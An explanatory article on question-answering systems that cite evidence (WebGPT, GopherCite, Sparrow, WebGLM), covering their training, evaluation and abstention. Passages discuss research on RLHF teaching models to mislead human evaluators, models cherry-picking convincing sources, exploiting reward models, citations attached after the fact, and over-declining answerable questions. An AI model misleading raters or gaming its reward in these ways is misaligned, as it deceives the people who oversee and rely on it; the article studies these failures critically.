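# GopherCite, Sparrow and WebGLM: question-answering systems that cite evidence, after WebGPT

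## WebGPT and why its answers carry references

WebGPT is a question-answering system that searches the web, copies passages from the pages it visits, and writes a paragraph-long answer with those passages attached. OpenAI announced it in December 2021. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) built it from GPT-3, a large language model, which continues a text by predicting what comes next. GPT-3 cannot look anything up on its own, and it often fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible but false statements. The passages attached to a WebGPT answer are references that readers can use to check it. GopherCite and Sparrow, both from DeepMind (2022), and WebGLM, from Tsinghua University (2023), later took up the idea.

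### Why raters need references

OpenAI used human judgments to improve WebGPT's answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and on many questions they can't. For example, a paragraph on how the body clears blood clots may read well but be wrong, and a rater without medical training has little to go on except how it reads. If raters prefer answers that contain such errors, the reward model learns to score those answers highly.

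How often this happens in practice is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave human evaluators three minutes to judge each one. After RLHF, the evaluators approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers, while the share of correct answers barely changed. But in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer, and had left the stories out of the reward model's input entirely. When they restored the full text, used a newer base model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They accept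 that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they re-ran only one of the settings, without human evaluators, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is still unknown. The flaw in the training code is relevant to WebGPT because a judge who can't see the source text can only reward an argument for sounding right.

OpenAI said it required WebGPT to cite sources so that raters could check whether a passage supports a claim, rather than decide whether the claim is true. Reading the passage is usually enough for that. Clear instructions are also easier to write for checking support than for checking truth, so raters agree more often and each judgment is more useful as training data. Nakano and colleagues told their raters to count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, and did not ask them to do their own research.

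Checking an answer's statements against cited evidence is easier than judging the whole answer, but it is also narrower. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compares 50 written justifications from WebGPT's raters with 50 from experts hired for the study to compare answers in fields such as biology and economics. The experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often (36 mentions against 20) and treated completeness as decisive twice as often. WebGPT's raters mostly checked statements against the evidence on the screen. The two groups judged different questions and different models' answers, so the exact ratios shouldn't carry much weight, but it is hard to see how a rater could notice that an answer omits a cause of baldness, say, from passages that don't mention it.

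### How WebGPT finds and uses its references

WebGPT works in a text-only web browser. At each step the model receives a written summary that includes the question, the visible part of the current page and its past actions. It replies with one command.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Click on a link | Opens the page |
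| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference, if that text is on the current page |
| Scroll, top, back | Moves around the page or returns to the previous one |
| End | Stops browsing, either to write an answer or to skip the question as nonsense or controversial |

The browser carries out the command and produces a new summary, and the cycle repeats. The model keeps no other memory of earlier steps. The software stores the page's title and domain name with each quoted passage. Browsing stops when the model issues an end command or reaches the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of references. If the model has at least one reference and has not skipped the question, it then receives the question and the saved passages and writes its answer from them. To prevent copying, OpenAI removed links to Reddit and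 Quora and blocked pages that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

One randomly chosen test question was why certain words came to be "bad". WebGPT collected five passages from three websites, including three from a single Vermont Public Radio page. It answered that there is no single reason because each word has its own history and its meaning varies between cultures and families. It cited the second passage, which makes the same point in similar words. A rater can confirm in a few seconds that the passage supports the answer, but this doesn't show whether Vermont Public Radio is right about swearing.

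### Data and training

Almost all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for a paragraph of plain explanation. OpenAI's contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes, in which they answered questions themselves using a graphical version of the same browser. They also made 21,548 comparisons, each taking about 10 minutes, in which they read two answers to the same question, along with their references, and chose the better one. Pairs of raters agreed 73% of the time, so the comparisons were fairly noisy even with references and detailed instructions.

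The comparison form included steps for grading the trustworthiness of sources and marking how well the references supported each claim, but most of these steps were usually optional. Training used only the final verdict of better, worse or equal. Support for individual claims therefore affected the model only by influencing a rater's overall preference.

Nakano and colleagues first taught GPT-3 to operate the browser through supervised fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on examples of the output they wanted. The examples were the commands and answers that the contractors had recorded. Fine-tuning on recorded human actions is called behavior cloning.

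They then trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. It reads a question and an answer with its references and outputs a single number, r. The difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

A system can use such scores in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers score higher. Best-of-n selection, also called reranking or rejection sampling, leaves the model unchanged. The system produces n answers and shows the one with the highest score. Suppose n is 4 and the question is why the sky is blue. The model browses and answers four times, and the reward model gives the answers scores of 0.2, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.7. The user sees the second answer. By the formula above,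 raters should prefer it to the first about 71% of the time.

Selection worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest behavior-cloned model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning was 58%, and combining reinforcement learning with selection brought little gain over selection alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that repeated attempts let the system visit many more websites and judge afterward which visits were useful. They also suspect that the reward model was easier to exploit through reinforcement learning, since few of its training comparisons came from models trained that way. Their main system therefore combines behavior cloning with best-of-64 selection, using a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

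### Results

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter model's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time on ELI5 questions held out from training, with ties counting as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators should reach about 50% at best, so Nakano and colleagues credit human feedback with most of the excess, although they allow that a model could also beat the demonstrators by being more consistent. The two sets of answers were about equally accurate, so raters must have preferred the model's largely for other qualities.

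A second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answer to each question, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Reddit answers seldom cite anything, so OpenAI removed the references from WebGPT's answers, hired new raters who had not seen the detailed criteria, and gave them minimal instructions. The best earlier system had won only 23% of such comparisons, though it used far less computing power.

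Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful, although the 69% result against Reddit answers is more striking. In the demonstrator comparison, both answers had references, so raters could check facts, and the detailed instructions made it clearer what a preference meant. The two answers were also similar in style, whereas a Reddit answer is easy to recognize even with the citations removed. Many Reddit answers are low-effort, and people on that forum want an original, simplified explanation, which WebGPT's raters were not told to look for. These are good reasons, but the demonstrator comparison has its own bias. It used the same rating procedure that produced the reward model's training data, so it partly measures how well best-of-64 selection had fitted OpenAI's criteria.

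ELI5 questions are seldom designed to draw out false answers, so OpenAI also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as true. Each answer also gets a separate grade for whether it is informative.

| | True | True and informative |
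|---|---|---|
| Human with internet access | 94% | 87% |
| WebGPT, 175 billion parameters | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-3, same size, with a prompt that encourages truthfulness | 58% | 21% |

The second column shows the bigger gain. GPT-3 with that prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT nearly always tried to answer. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, WebGPT said you might cut yourself and make people angry, while GPT-3 with an ordinary question-answering prompt said you would have seven years of bad luck. But WebGPT also relied on an unreliable source to say that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The 75% is slightly too high because OpenAI shortened the answers for this test and accidentally left about 3% of them empty, which counted as true.

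These scores are old. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, was probably close to human level on a version that offers one true and one false answer. However, in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) separated that version's true answers from its false ones with 69% accuracy using only surface features such as negation and length, without looking at the questions. WebGPT wrote free-form answers that people graded, so this shortcut does not affect its result.

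### The worry about cherry-picked references

Nakano and colleagues warn that their training procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Raters see only the passages the model saved, so a one-sided answer with good quotes can score as well as a fair one. Best-of-64 selection then picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. The researchers expected the problem to grow, writing that a sufficiently capable model "would cherry-pick sources it expects humans to find convincing".

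The WebGPT paper reports early signs of this problem in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question assumed. In a small experiment, questions about conspiracy theories and misconceptions were phrased in a skeptical, a neutral and an affirming way ("Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). The affirming versions drew inaccurate answers more often, though the sample of 60 questions was too small to be conclusive. The paper proposes debate as a remedy, with models trained to find evidence both for and against a claim, so that the rater also sees what a single model would have left out.

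References can mislead ordinary readers too, because few check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate their trust in its answers. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had attached them at random, though random citations raised it less than relevant ones. Participants checked a citation in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Readers who do check can still find errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports with citations and found that the links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but that factual accuracy was the weakest point for every provider.

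### What the successors changed

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) changed the form of the evidence. Their system, GopherCite, gives a word-for-word quote that should by itself convince a rater of the whole answer. They tested it on ELI5 and on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with short answers from Wikipedia.

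DeepMind also let GopherCite reply "I don't know" when its best answer scores too low, and let Sparrow, a dialogue system, leave out evidence when a reply doesn't need any.

The remaining change was to reduce the labor and computation required. WebGPT's data took roughly 5,000 hours of skilled work, at 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, and its best results required 64 rounds of browsing and writing for every question. *WebGLM* (2023) aimed for similar quality with a much smaller model and without expert annotators.

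## GopherCite's verified quotes and what they prove

GopherCite answers a question with a short claim and one quote from a web page. DeepMind built it by further training Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Software ensures that the quote appears word for word in the cited page, and human raters judge whether it supports the claim. On a small set of real Google queries, they judged that it did for 80% of the answers. But an answer can be false even when its quote is exact and convincing, and the quote may not be the reason the model gave that answer.

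### How GopherCite finds and writes a quote

GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search unchanged, apart from site filters such as one that kept Reddit out of the results for ELI5 questions. Software downloads the text of up to ten result pages and cuts each to an extract around the snippet Google displayed. Instead of browsing, Gopher reads one extract at a time, up to about 4,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and writes an answer with a quote. It goes through the pages several times, and a reward model picks the best answer.

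WebGPT can search several times and answers from short saved passages, whereas GopherCite searches only once but reads much more of each page. Google's LaMDA, a dialogue system from the same period, also learned to write search queries, as WebGPT did, but it supported its answers with only a web address. A reader checking one of LaMDA's answers has to open the page and find the relevant sentence, while GopherCite shows that sentence next to the claim.

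Gopher writes the claim, the page title and the quote as one string, with fixed markers around each part so that software can separate the parts. In one example from Menick and colleagues, about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog." and the title is "Scooby-Doo". The quote is a sentence that introduces the show's four teenagers "and their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

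To keep quotes exact, DeepMind used constrained sampling. A language model writes by choosing one token after another. Gopher can choose any token while it writes the claim, but once it starts the quote, the software blocks every token that would not continue a passage in the extract. After "their talking Great", for instance, Gopher could write "Dane" but not "Pyrenees". Without this constraint, the fine-tuned model copied passages exactly only about 75% of the time. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that newer models still often produce quotes that differ from the source by a few tokens, and tests a similar constraint as a remedy.

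### Training without human demonstrations

Menick and colleagues had no recorded demonstrations like WebGPT's, so they used few-shot prompting, putting a few worked examples in Gopher's prompt and having it continue the pattern. Gopher produced tens of thousands of candidate answers this way. Raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers used about 5,000 of these for supervised fine-tuning. They stopped after just 60 training steps because they wanted Gopher to learn the format but otherwise change as little as possible.

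DeepMind then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 33,242 pairs of answers. It predicts which answer raters would prefer and whether they would accept each answer's quote as support. The model receives the question, the claim and the quote, but not the rest of the page, because DeepMind wanted it to have the same information as the raters. As a result, neither the model nor the raters could detect whether the next sentence on the page contradicted the quote. Some of the pairs came from people comparing Gopher's answers, but the researchers generated 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, to make the model better at recognizing support.

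Finally, they applied reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. They collected new ratings of the improved model's answers and repeated the process. They went through it four times for short-answer questions and twice more for ELI5.

### What "supported and plausible" means

Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quote was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". They were to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any further information or knew that the answer was false.

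An answer can pass only one of the two tests, plausibility and support. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in the poem *9-3*, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977 and quoted verses that contain no date. Raters found this answer plausible but unsupported. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quote contained that claim, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing and raters marked it implausible.

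DeepMind told raters not to look anything up and showed them the page's title but not its address. In its published instructions, DeepMind also told them that every quote came from Wikipedia, which they should assume is always correct, although the best version of GopherCite drew on the whole web. The ratings therefore measure whether a quote would justify the claim if its source were reliable.

### How often the quotes supported the answers

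The table gives the percentage of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible when GopherCite had to answer every question. The margins are 90% confidence intervals.

| | Natural Questions (115 questions) | ELI5 (121 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one answer | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| With reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned model, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
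| With reinforcement learning, best of 64 (Natural Questions) or 16 (ELI5) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5 ± 5.7 | none available |

Annotators marked the human answers in Wikipedia when they created Natural Questions. GopherCite's best score is four questions below the human score, well within the margin of error.

The questions were fairly easy, though. On Natural Questions, raters accepted 19% of the human answers even when the only evidence was the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. For ELI5, the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer included a link, and they acknowledge that this favors questions a system can answer with evidence. They also chose 64 and 16 samples because those numbers gave the best ratings, apparently on the same questions, so the top scores are probably slightly too high.

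Most of the improvement came from best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning added about 10 percentage points on both datasets when the model gave a single answer. Combining it with selection still helped on ELI5, but on Natural Questions the combination scored about 5 points lower than selection alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Nakano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with WebGPT. Both teams suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so there is less to gain from selecting among them. DeepMind also used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions during reinforcement learning, which may be why the combination beat selection alone only on ELI5.

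### Supported answers that are false

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the fireman in the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible. Their comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true, so under a strict reading of the instructions they should have rejected the answers. The training data had not covered cases like these.

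Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues had raters judge whether the quotes supported GopherCite's answers to the test and, in a separate rating without the quotes, whether the answers were true.

| | Supported and plausible | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a question-answering prompt | not tested | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
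| GopherCite, fine-tuned, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Learning to quote barely changed the combined score, and GopherCite gave true answers less often than Gopher did. This is probably partly because Gopher avoided more questions, since an evasive answer counts as true.

WebGPT's combined score was 54%. GPT-3, the model it started from, had scored about the same as Gopher, so a better starting model probably doesn't explain the gap. However, DeepMind's raters saw TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers next to GopherCite's bare claim, while OpenAI's raters judged the first 50 tokens of a WebGPT answer, which left room for some explanation. WebGPT also chose from 64 answers, compared with GopherCite's 16. These differences make the exact size of the gap unreliable, but they seem unlikely to account for all 32 points.

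Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's improvement over GPT-3 to its tendency to use reliable sources. Bing filters its search results, and OpenAI asked its contractors for trustworthy references. A search engine also filtered GopherCite's sources, but DeepMind told its raters to trust the source. These different instructions could well explain much of the difference between the two systems' results, although neither team tested this by changing only the instructions about sources.

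Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, provide some indirect evidence that the choice of source matters. They trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory, without a search engine or human ratings. For each question, the model wrote several answers, and software scored how much of each one appeared in Wikipedia:

score = (25-character sequences in the answer that also occur in Wikipedia) / (all 25-character sequences in the answer)

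They paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones of similar length and trained the model to prefer the former. For Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, the average score on Natural Questions rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Its rate of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose modestly, from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the training had rewarded only quotation. But 25 characters is only about five words, so a model could score well by joining genuine fragments into a sentence that no Wikipedia article contains.

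GopherCite also has to support its answers with quotes, which would be a problem even with better sources. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite has little to quote for the true answer, but it can quote the slogan for the false one. It does better when someone has written a correction. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the 10% myth. Training a model to give supported answers can therefore push it toward a misconception when the misconception is easier to quote than the truth. Menick and colleagues suggest also allowing arguments from common sense.

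It is unknown how often supported answers are false on ordinary questions. Geoffrey Irving, one of GopherCite's developers, told the podcast host Filan in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he thought this was quite infrequent on Natural Questions and ELI5, but that the team had no good estimate. Yet Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) wrote in *GopherCite*, DeepMind's announcement, that participants had found the system to answer fact-seeking questions "correctly" about 80% of the time. The participants had judged whether answers were plausible and supported, which is a weaker test than correctness.

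### What a single quote leaves out

Nakano and colleagues worried that WebGPT would cherry-pick its references, and a system that shows only one quote has even less room for contrary evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a quote from a scientific study that sounds convincing until the reader learns that several other teams failed to replicate it. A quote can also present one side of a contested question as settled.

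Some true claims have no suitable quote. To support "No US President was ever an AI researcher", GopherCite would need a page that happens to say so, or a list of every president's occupations. To support a claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's plant articles contain the word "foam", someone would have to count the articles. Other claims follow only from several pieces of evidence and an argument that connects them.

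Like WebGPT's developers, DeepMind proposes debate as a remedy. A second model looking for quotes against the claim could find the failed replications. It would also help with the claim about presidents, because one counterexample would refute the claim, and the claim would stand if the model found none. Menick and colleagues accept that statistical claims would need something stronger. Debate also works only if the second model can find the evidence that the first left out. GopherCite did not include a second model for debate. Irving told Filan that the team had deliberately started with a single quote and planned to add multiple quotes and adversarial replies later.

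### Whether the quote is the reason for the answer

A quote is faithful if it shows why the model gave its answer. Menick and colleagues say that their method doesn't try to guarantee this. GopherCite writes the claim first and then looks for a quote to go with it, as their formula for the probability of an answer shows:

P(claim, quote | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quote | claim, question, pages)

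Gopher's input includes the page when it writes the claim, so the quoted sentence may well have influenced the claim. But the answer could also come from Gopher's original training, with a matching sentence found afterward. The rater would see the same claim and quote in both cases. Irving said that telling them apart would require interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model.

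This may not matter to a reader who only wants to check a fact, since a good quote supports the claim however the model found it. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model relies on its sources, for example because those sources have changed since its training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term "post-rationalization" for citations that a model attaches to an answer it already had. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing test and put the figure at about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also tested three search models trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, and found them no more faithful than the model they started from.

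### Exact quotes and citations in current systems

Exact quotation is now a standard feature. Anthropic (2025) added one called Citations to the interface developers use for its Claude models. The software splits a document into sentences and Claude points to the ones it relies on. The software then copies their text from the document, so Claude can't misquote it. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, all its active models support the feature, but developers who use it to extract data should check that every value has a citation, because the interface doesn't guarantee one.

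Models find it harder to choose quotes that fully support a claim than to copy quotes exactly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 222 artificial questions based on four US medical guidelines, with instructions to attach an exact quote to every claim. Claude Opus 5 did so for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3% full support. The test relied on a prompt, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's Citations feature. An AI judge assessed whether the quotes fully supported each claim, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

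In most failures, the quote supported only part of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy and quoted a passage that recommends the aspirin but doesn't mention the week. When the judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of it. Explicitly prompting for support on every point helped most models but didn't close the gap. GopherCite's 80% isn't directly comparable, because its claims were short and human raters judged them, but DeepMind had trained it specifically on whether a quote supports a claim.

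Public search products have made errors even in ordinary citations. Auditors found inaccurate ones in AI search engines in 2023. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from services including ChatGPT, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini and split them into individual statements. It recorded which sources each statement cited and used GPT-5 to judge which sources actually supported it. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% in the "deep research" versions, which search at length and write reports. GPT-5's verdicts agreed only moderately with human annotators' (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks), so small differences between products mean little.

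The audit also found the one-sidedness that worried GopherCite's developers. On questions about contested issues, ChatGPT's deep research version gave only one side 54.7% of the time, and Copilot's did so 94.8% of the time. Exact quotes would not fix this, because every quote in a one-sided answer can be accurate.

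## When to decline and when to show evidence

GopherCite and Sparrow both use reward model scores to pick the best answer. The scores also determine whether GopherCite answers at all and whether Sparrow's reply includes evidence.

### How GopherCite declines

In selective prediction, a system answers only the questions it is likely to answer well. It scores each answer and declines when the score is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it attempts. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, but the remaining answers are better on average if the scores reflect answer quality.

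GopherCite replaces its best answer with "I don't know" when the reward model's score for that answer falls below a threshold, which is the same for every question. Menick and colleagues trained the language model to answer every question directly, so it never learned to abstain. Because the software makes the substitution after the model answers, an operator can adjust the coverage without retraining. WebGPT learned to give evasive answers from its human demonstrations, some of which dodged the question. Its answers can be evasive to different degrees, but it has no threshold for an operator to adjust.

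DeepMind also tested two thresholds based on likelihood, the probability that a language model gives to the answer it has written. One used the fine-tuned model and the other used the model after reinforcement learning. The reward model's score separated good answers from bad ones better than either, probably because likelihood depends on wording as well as content. A correct explanation that can be worded in many ways may get a lower likelihood than a misconception with one familiar phrasing.

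A single threshold works for all questions, which is surprising because GopherCite's reward model learned mainly from comparisons between answers to the same question. Those comparisons depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to one question would leave the predicted preferences unchanged but could lift all those answers over the threshold. The reward model also learned to predict whether raters would find each answer supported and plausible, which may have kept its scores comparable across questions. DeepMind addressed the problem more directly for Sparrow. Raters marked comparisons in which every reply was poor, and training pushed the scores of those replies below zero.

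### What declining gains and costs

When GopherCite attempted only 70% of the questions, raters found about 90% of its answers supported and plausible on Natural Questions, up from 80%, and about 80% on ELI5, up from 67%. The table shows the results for 100 questions, counting supported and plausible answers as good.

| | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering all 100 | 80 good, 20 bad | 67 good, 33 bad |
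| Answering 70 | 63 good, 7 bad | 56 good, 14 bad |
| Bad answers avoided | 13 | 19 |
| Good answers lost | 17 | 11 |

Declining 30 questions at random would avoid about 6 bad answers on Natural Questions and 10 on ELI5. Using the reward model to choose which questions to decline avoids roughly twice as many, but more than half of the answers it withholds on Natural Questions are good.

Whether declining to answer is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad answer does. Suppose a good answer earns one point, a bad one loses a point and "I don't know" scores zero. Declining raises the total on ELI5 from 34 to 42 but lowers it on Natural Questions from 60 to 56. It would raise the Natural Questions total only if a bad answer lost more than about 1.3 points.

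The 90% isn't directly comparable to the 83.5% that human answers scored on Natural Questions, because the human answers covered every question. People would probably also do better if they could skip the hardest third, a comparison DeepMind left to future work. The 90% also comes from only about 80 attempted questions, so the margin of error is roughly 5 or 6 points at 90% confidence.

The threshold can't filter out a false answer with convincing support, such as the one about Red Bull, because the score predicts only whether raters will accept an answer.

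### Abstention in newer models

A benchmark that counted only good answers would rank GopherCite higher without abstention, since it would score 80 on Natural Questions without it and 63 with it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of grading helps explain why models still make things up. They imagine two similar models, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher because some guesses are right and "I don't know" gets no points. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with instructions to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalizing abstention, because adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place. That incentive is real, but we can't tell from their argument alone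 how much hallucination it causes.

Larger models don't necessarily abstain better. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, such as how much of a drug to give a dog of unknown weight when the dose is per kilogram. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they started from, and often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

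*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but don't use them to abstain. If those signs are reliable, a separate score and threshold like GopherCite's might use them to decide when to decline. The system would probably still decline some questions it could have answered well. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the models that most often declined questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

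### How Sparrow chooses between replies

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a system built from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. Some questions in a conversation, such as "How are you?", need no evidence, and others make sense only in context. A user who has asked about the astronauts on the International Space Station, for example, might then ask "What do they do up there?" GopherCite would search Google for those exact words, but Sparrow writes its own search query and can take the earlier turns into account.

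Sparrow prepares eight replies for each turn:

1. It writes four replies without searching.
2. It writes two search queries, and software retrieves two Google results for each.
3. The software cuts each result to a fragment of up to 500 characters around Google's snippet.
4. Sparrow writes one reply from each of the four fragments.

Two reward models then score all eight. One predicts which reply raters would prefer. The other estimates whether Sparrow has followed each of a list of rules, such as not offering financial advice. The system combines their outputs as follows:

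score = e^p / (e^p + e^a) × (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Here p is the reply's preference score, a is the average preference score on a validation set, and each r is the estimated probability that Sparrow has followed one of the n rules. The first part is the predicted chance that raters would prefer this reply to one with an average score. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities. The user sees the reply with the highest combined score, with its fragment if it has one.

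Sparrow learned from raters' preferences when to use evidence. The raters chose among four replies, two with evidence and two without, so each choice also indicated whether the evidence was worth showing.

Unlike GopherCite, Sparrow doesn't pick its quote from a long extract, because the conversation already takes up much of the text the model can read at once. The fragment is fixed before Sparrow writes its reply, so Sparrow can't search the page afterward for a convenient sentence. But the reward model can still favor whichever of the four fragments looks most convincing, and each reply can draw on only one.

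### How well Sparrow used evidence

Before seeing any replies, raters said whether Sparrow's next one should rely on an internet search. Sparrow made the same choice in about 90% of 631 turns. Glaese and colleagues had added 100 conversational questions to this test because most of their other questions called for facts. In 7% of turns, raters wanted evidence but Sparrow showed none. Raters changed their minds in about half of these cases after reading the reply. In others, Sparrow had declined a question that would have led it to break a rule, or the search results were poor.

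When Sparrow showed evidence for a factual reply, raters found the reply supported and plausible 78% of the time. The prompted version of Chinchilla, which had no further training but used the same best-of-eight selection, reached 71% but showed evidence slightly more often. Multiplying how often a model showed evidence by how often those replies were supported and plausible gives the share of all factual turns that received such a reply.

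| Best of eight replies | Showed evidence when needed | Supported and plausible when shown | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Chinchilla | 88% | 71% (345 replies) | 62% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 91% | 76% (364 replies) | 69% |
| Sparrow, with reinforcement learning | 84% | 78% (220 replies) | 66% |

Measured this way, Sparrow's lead over the prompted model shrinks from 7 points to about 3, and the fine-tuned model does slightly better than Sparrow. The 7-point lead is also uncertain. The paper calls its margins here 90% intervals, but they match only one standard error. Recalculated 90% margins are about ±4.6 points for Sparrow and ±4.0 for the prompted model, so the intervals overlap. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the true difference could be very small.

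### Whether Sparrow's replies were true

Some of the Sparrow paper's authors also checked how often Sparrow's replies were true. Participants asked factual questions in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with prompted Chinchilla, which had no search. The authors then fact-checked the replies against outside sources, ignoring any evidence Sparrow had shown.

| | True or mostly true | True |
|---|---|---|
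| Prompted Chinchilla, no search | 63% | 44% |
| Sparrow | 82% | 63% |

This measures truth more directly than the supported and plausible rate. But Sparrow had both search and further training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evidence contributed. The authors were also judging their own system, and could probably often recognize it from the evidence beside its replies. They left out replies they were unsure about. Participants weren't trying to make Sparrow give wrong answers, which Glaese and colleagues say is easy to do.

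### Sparrow compared with GopherCite

DeepMind also compared Sparrow with GopherCite on the 121 ELI5 questions from GopherCite's evaluation. Sparrow had to search every time and chose the best of 4 replies, while GopherCite chose the best of 16. Raters found 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's supported and plausible, each with a 90% margin of about 7 points. Yet they preferred Sparrow's answers 63% of the time (90% interval 56–70%).

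GopherCite had scored 66.9% on the same questions in its own paper, also with the best of 16 answers. The drop to 59% amounts to about ten questions. The intervals around the two scores overlap, so the drop could be chance, or the new raters may have been stricter. Either way, Sparrow's 54% should be compared with the 59% from the same test. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a 5-point lead for Sparrow to a 15-point lead for GopherCite. Glaese and colleagues call the results similar, which is fair for a test this small, but the test doesn't establish that the systems support their answers equally well.

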